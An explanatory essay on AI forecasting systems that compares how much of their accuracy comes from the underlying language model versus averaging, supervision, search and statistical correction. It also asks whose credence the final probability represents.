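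## Whether a bot's probability belongs to the model or its scaffold

A forecasting bot can submit a probability that its language model never produced, because the scaffold may average several of the model's answers or pass the result through a formula. The tournament scores the whole bot, but researchers can measure how much of its accuracy comes from the model by removing or replacing parts. It is harder to say whether the final number is anyone's degree of belief.

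### A forecast's path through the AIA Forecaster

Suppose someone asks Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster whether a country's parliament will pass a budget by the end of the month. The system starts ten separate runs of its underlying model, normally OpenAI's o3. Each run generates a search query and uses the results to choose what to search for next. Six runs retrieve a report that a small party has agreed to support the budget, and they forecast 80%. The other four don't retrieve it and forecast 55%, so the average forecast is 70%.

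The system then gives the reasoning from all ten runs to a supervisor, which is another call to a language model. The supervisor identifies the disagreement about the small party, searches for more news and makes a new forecast. It also rates its confidence that the new forecast moves in the right direction. If it forecasts 80% with high confidence, that figure replaces the average. If its confidence is medium or low, the system keeps the average of 70%.

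Finally, the system multiplies the log-odds by √3. This turns 80% into 92%, or 70% into 81%. No run gave either number.

| Step | What the scaffold does | What the underlying model does |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Provides the search tool and news archive | Writes each query and decides when to stop |
| Forecast | Asks the question in ten separate runs | Weighs the evidence and states a probability |
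| Supervision | Passes on the reasoning and discards less confident changes | Finds disagreements, searches again and states a new probability |
| Averaging | Computes the mean when there is no confident change | Nothing |
| Correction | Multiplies the log-odds by √3 | Nothing |

### Cassi's several models and xAI's simple design

In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues described Cassi AI's system, which breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for articles and keeps the recent and relevant ones. Two models, o3 and GPT-5, make forecasts. Another language model then reads their reasoning and writes the final forecast.

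On questions from prediction platforms, the system compares this forecast with the market price. If the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the Brier score by almost 0.01. Cassi applies no statistical correction afterwards, because it finds that current models are already broadly calibrated. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi had refined how the system gathers and combines information but kept the overall design.

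A language model writes Cassi's final probability, unlike the AIA Forecaster's. But that model relies on reasoning from other models, so it is unclear which model the probability belongs to.

xAI's entry was much simpler. It gave a preview version of Grok 4.20 the question and the usual Grok tools for searching and running code, then averaged eight forecasts. In January this entry and Cassi's were tied for second place on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters. The tie does not show that Cassi's extra steps were useless, because the two systems used different underlying models.

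Different scaffolds can also produce similar numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two commercial systems whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system used several subagents, cited 212 sources and answered 7%, while Preseen's answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The two systems may agree because their models reason alike or because they found the same public evidence.

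### What each part adds to accuracy

Alur and colleagues tested versions of the AIA Forecaster on the same 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of ten runs without search | 0.1230 |
| One run with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs with search | 0.1140 |
| With search and the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| With search, the supervisor and the correction | 0.1076 |

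Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, and o3 without any search made almost 90% of the improvement from 0.25 to 0.1076. This measure favors o3 because 50% is a very weak baseline. The rest of the improvement still matters for comparisons with people, because the system scored better than the superforecasters' median forecast only after the statistical correction. But that median combines several people's forecasts, so it may not be any one person's opinion either.

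Search made the largest difference, 0.0090, and some of that came from the model's own skill. When the model had to write three queries in advance, switching to a better search provider improved the score by about 0.0043, from 0.1217 to 0.1174. Letting the model choose each query after reading earlier results improved the score by about 0.0034 with either provider.

The effect of search looked far larger in a live test in August 2025. On 64 markets that closed within days, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The version without search did much worse than always forecasting 50%. The training data of o3 ended before the 2024 US election, so without search the model was answering questions about politics and the economy with badly outdated information. If this version kept the √3 correction, it would have made such errors larger.

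Search probably helps less in general than it did on those 64 markets. On the 1,750 markets that were still open, search reduced the average squared distance from the market price by about 0.04. If the market's errors are unrelated to its disagreements with the bot, search would improve the Brier score there by the same amount, not by 0.26. The latest news may matter most in markets that close within days.

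The supervisor helped only when it could search. Without search, a supervisor that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, and one that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191. Both did worse than the plain average, and Alur and colleagues saw from the models' reasoning that they gave too much weight to outliers. Even with search, the supervisor improved on the average by only 0.0015. On a separate set of 1,610 market questions, the system did slightly worse with the supervisor (0.1258) than without it (0.1242).

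Replacing the underlying model made a bigger difference. On those market questions, scores without the supervisor ranged from 0.1195 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.1485 for GPT-4o. That range is about four times as wide as the range across the three kinds of supervisor, though those were tested on different questions. GPT-5 scored 0.1412, well behind the older o3, so a model's score may partly reflect how well it suits the scaffold.

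This was a backtest, and training cutoffs make the top score doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4's training data ran to March 2025, but some forecasts were dated January 1 that year, so the model could have already learned about later events.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120b, scored 0.1076 and seemed to beat the market's 0.1106, but 17% of its searches, affecting 57% of the questions, had returned information from after the forecast date. The underlying model writes the search queries, so replacing it also changes the evidence that the scaffold returns. A model swap therefore measures the combined skill of finding and weighing evidence.

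### Template bots and surveys of bot makers

Metaculus tests models with template bots, which share one simple scaffold and differ mainly in the underlying model. It ran 65 of them in spring 2026. The best, which used GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting, outscored the other template bots by an average of 11.3 points per question. A bot using DeepSeek-R1 and the same news service outscored the others by an average of 3.2 points.

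Metaculus also ran DeepSeek-R1 with eleven search setups, including one with no search. The best averaged 3.5 points, and most of the differences between setups could have been noise. Even the confidence interval for the bot without research overlapped with the interval for the bot using the standard news service. This is weaker evidence for search than the AIA Forecaster's live result, although overlapping intervals can hide a real difference when the bots answer the same questions.

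A template bot using OpenAI's o1 won the tournament in early 2025. Wilson and Bash concluded that the underlying model mattered most and that prompts and other software added only marginal gains. The GPT-4o template bot's results support this conclusion. Its software changed only slightly, but it fell from 4th in the third quarter of 2024 to 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 as better models entered.

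In that 2025 season, Metaculus also compared independent bots with template bots that used the same or similar models. The winner, Panshul42, wrote separate research reports on historical rates and case details, then combined five forecasts from three models. It scored 5,899 points in total, compared with 5,131 for the o3 template bot. TomL2bot, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 3,288, and the template bot using the same model scored 1,535. In both pairs, the confidence intervals for the average scores overlapped.

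The template bots then fell behind. The best one placed 2nd of 96 in mid-2025, 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus took the decline as a sign that scaffolds were improving. But 18th of 173 is about the same relative position as 14th of 134, so the decline happened between mid-2025 and the fall. Newer models may also explain some of the gap in spring, because Metaculus left its template bots unchanged during the season while other entrants could upgrade. Nine of the ten highest-scoring bot makers who answered its survey used GPT-5.4.

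After the fall 2025 season, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers and concluded that scaffold choices make a much larger difference when everyone uses frontier models. Metaculus later reported that 34 of the 39 had used a frontier model. Prize winners made about 28 language model calls per question, compared with seven for the others.

This finding is easy to misread because the survey explains only the differences between bots. If every bot used the same model, the scaffold would account for all the differences in score, even if the bots' accuracy came almost entirely from the model.

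The survey's more specific findings mostly disappeared in spring 2026, when Metaculus correlated 33 features of bots with their scores.

| Practice | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Capping extreme forecasts | 0.48, among prize winners | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates | 0.38, among prize winners | 0.02 |

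The strongest correlation in spring, 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. No feature was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Only prize winners had to answer the survey, so the answers also provide little information about unsuccessful bots that used the same methods.

### The scaffold's lead in months

The gain from a scaffold can also be measured by how long model improvements would take to match it. Metaculus estimates around nine months. In fall 2025, the top five bots with elaborate scaffolds beat their template-bot baseline by 5 to 11 points per question, and the best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing those margins by the monthly improvement gives 6 to 12 months.

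At the same rate, TomL2bot's lead over its template bot in mid-2025 would equal about five and a half months, and Panshul42's about two and a half. These figures are rough, but they are consistent with the template bots' fall in the rankings later that year. The nine-month figure may be too high for a typical bot, because bots reach the top five partly through luck.

The estimate may also be out of date. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten noted that the estimate was about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it understated the progress of the best systems. If models learn to do what scaffolds now do for them, the lead could shrink again.

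### Training on resolved outcomes

Developers can build forecasting skill into a model by training it on questions whose answers are known. Typically, the model gets a question with news from before the outcome and answers it several times, writing out its reasoning each time. A program scores the stated probabilities. Training then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the better-scoring answers more likely.

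Suppose the model gives four answers to a question, 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the answers earn −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, for an average of −0.155. Training makes the reasoning behind the two above-average answers, 70% and 90%, more likely and the rest less likely, without anyone having to judge whether the reasoning was good. The most confident answer scores best on this question, but over thousands of questions unjustified confidence lowers the average score.

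Turtel and colleagues applied this kind of reinforcement learning to forecasting in 2025. Direct preference optimization, an alternative, compares two answers to the same question and trains the model to favor the one closer to the outcome.

Training a model can improve its forecasts as much as adding a scaffold does. In the later study by Turtel and colleagues, training improved GPT-OSS-120b's Brier score by about 0.02, with the same kind of news summaries in the prompt before and after. The AIA Forecaster's search, supervisor and correction together improved its Brier score by about 0.015, though on different questions.

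Metaculus reports that the forecasting company Mantic, working with the AI company Thinking Machines, raised the same model's backtest score from 38.6 to 45.8 by training it. On this scale, a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. For yes-or-no questions, the improvement is like raising the probability assigned to what happened from 65% to 69%. The trained model matched Gemini 3 Pro. Foresight-32B, another model trained on outcomes, scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model that was only prompted. None of the trained open models that Metaculus reviewed had beaten the best general models of the time.

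Training can replace a statistical correction. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, Platt scaling helped the ordinary Qwen3-32B but not the version trained on outcomes, whose uncorrected probabilities already resembled the ordinary model's corrected ones.

A probability that the model has been trained to state is more plausibly the model's own, since the model writes it. But the training rewards only what the model states. The model may have learned to write 70% where it used to write 60%, while otherwise still acting as if the probability were 60%. Offering it bets before and after training would show whether its credence had changed too.

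### Whose credence the final number could be

Part of a system can make a forecast more accurate without the judgment belonging to that part. A doctor may owe most of her accuracy to a scanner, but the diagnosis is still hers. The AIA Forecaster's search tool resembles the scanner, since it supplies evidence before the model states a probability. Averaging and correction are different because they change the number after the model has stated it.

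The budget forecast of 81% was higher than any of the ten runs' forecasts. A person who follows the same story for ten days could also reach 81%. She might write 80% in her notebook on six days and 55% on the other four. She could then average the figures with a calculator, remember that she is usually too cautious, and use a formula to raise the average from 70% to 81%.

If only a single run can have a credence, nothing in the system has a credence of 81%, because six runs had 80% and four had 55%. The person's case is different because she reads the final 81%, accepts it and can act on it. Each run finished before the system computed the average, so none of them received the result.

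A credence could also belong to the model given its evidence, as the forecast it tends to make after reading certain articles. The model's credence would then be 80% with the report about the small party and 55% without it. Neither the 70% average nor the corrected 81% is its credence given either set of evidence. The person's notebook solves this problem by putting all her evidence in front of her at once.

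The supervisor does something similar for the model. If it reads the reasoning of all ten runs and answers 85%, that can be the model's credence given everything the runs found, even if none of them produced that number. In tests by Alur and colleagues, the searching supervisor's forecast was closer to the outcome than any of the ten runs' forecasts on 3.8% of questions. An average can't do this because it lies between the highest and lowest forecasts. On this account, Cassi's final forecast could be the credence of the language model that writes it, informed by the other models.

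The corrected 81% belongs most naturally to the whole system. The system responds to evidence, and if connected to a trading account, it could buy a ticket at 75 cents because its forecast was 81%. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if the person always has it at hand and trusts it without checking. By the same reasoning, a calculator and a formula could be part of a system that has beliefs.

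But the person also uses her 81% when she plans her work or answers a related question, whereas the AIA Forecaster submits its number and starts again on the next question. The system would be a stronger candidate for the owner of the probability if it stored its forecasts and used them consistently in later forecasts and decisions.

Or perhaps nobody holds the credence. An insurer's formula may give a driver a 2% chance of an accident this year, although no employee has ever thought about that driver. The 81% could likewise be just a useful statistic. A person can also submit the output of her company's model without believing it. So using a calculator does not settle whether a number is her credence. It becomes her credence if she accepts it and lets it guide what she does.

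By this standard, the forecasts from the runs and the supervisor most plausibly belong to the model given its evidence. The corrected number, which is the only one a tournament scores, is at most a credence of the whole system, and the case for that is still weak.

### An experiment to separate the contributions

Researchers could test how well a model finds evidence separately from how well it weighs that evidence. They could have two models search for news on the same live questions, save the articles each one finds, and then have each model forecast from both sets. The scores in this table are invented.

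| | Articles found by model A | Articles found by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts by model A | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Forecasts by model B | 0.120 | 0.140 |

A's articles improve the score by 0.020 whichever model reads them, and having A read the articles improves it by 0.010 whichever model found them. An ordinary model swap would show only the combined difference, between 0.110 and 0.140. If one model did unusually well with its own articles, that would be evidence that it searches for articles it can use well.

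Each model should make ten forecasts from each set of articles. Researchers could then add averaging, a supervisor and a correction one at a time, in different orders, because each step's value can depend on which others are present. They would have to fit the correction to earlier questions.

Small effects would take many more questions to detect than large ones. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.05 per question, reliably detecting a gain of 0.0015 from a supervisor would take about 8,700 independent questions. Detecting a gain of 0.009 from search would take about 970, even if the standard deviation were twice as large.

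To test whether the credence belongs to the model or its scaffold, researchers could continue each run's conversation after the forecast and offer the model bets. They would give some runs no further information. They would give others the system's final number and explain how the system calculated it. They would give a third group the same number but say that the calculation used forecasts for a different question.

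A run that gave 55% and is shown nothing more should not pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A run that is shown the final number, 81%, should buy the ticket at that price, as the person with the calculator would. If runs in the third group also buy it, the model is following whatever number it last read. If they keep to their own 55%, the runs that accepted the 81% probably did so for a reason.
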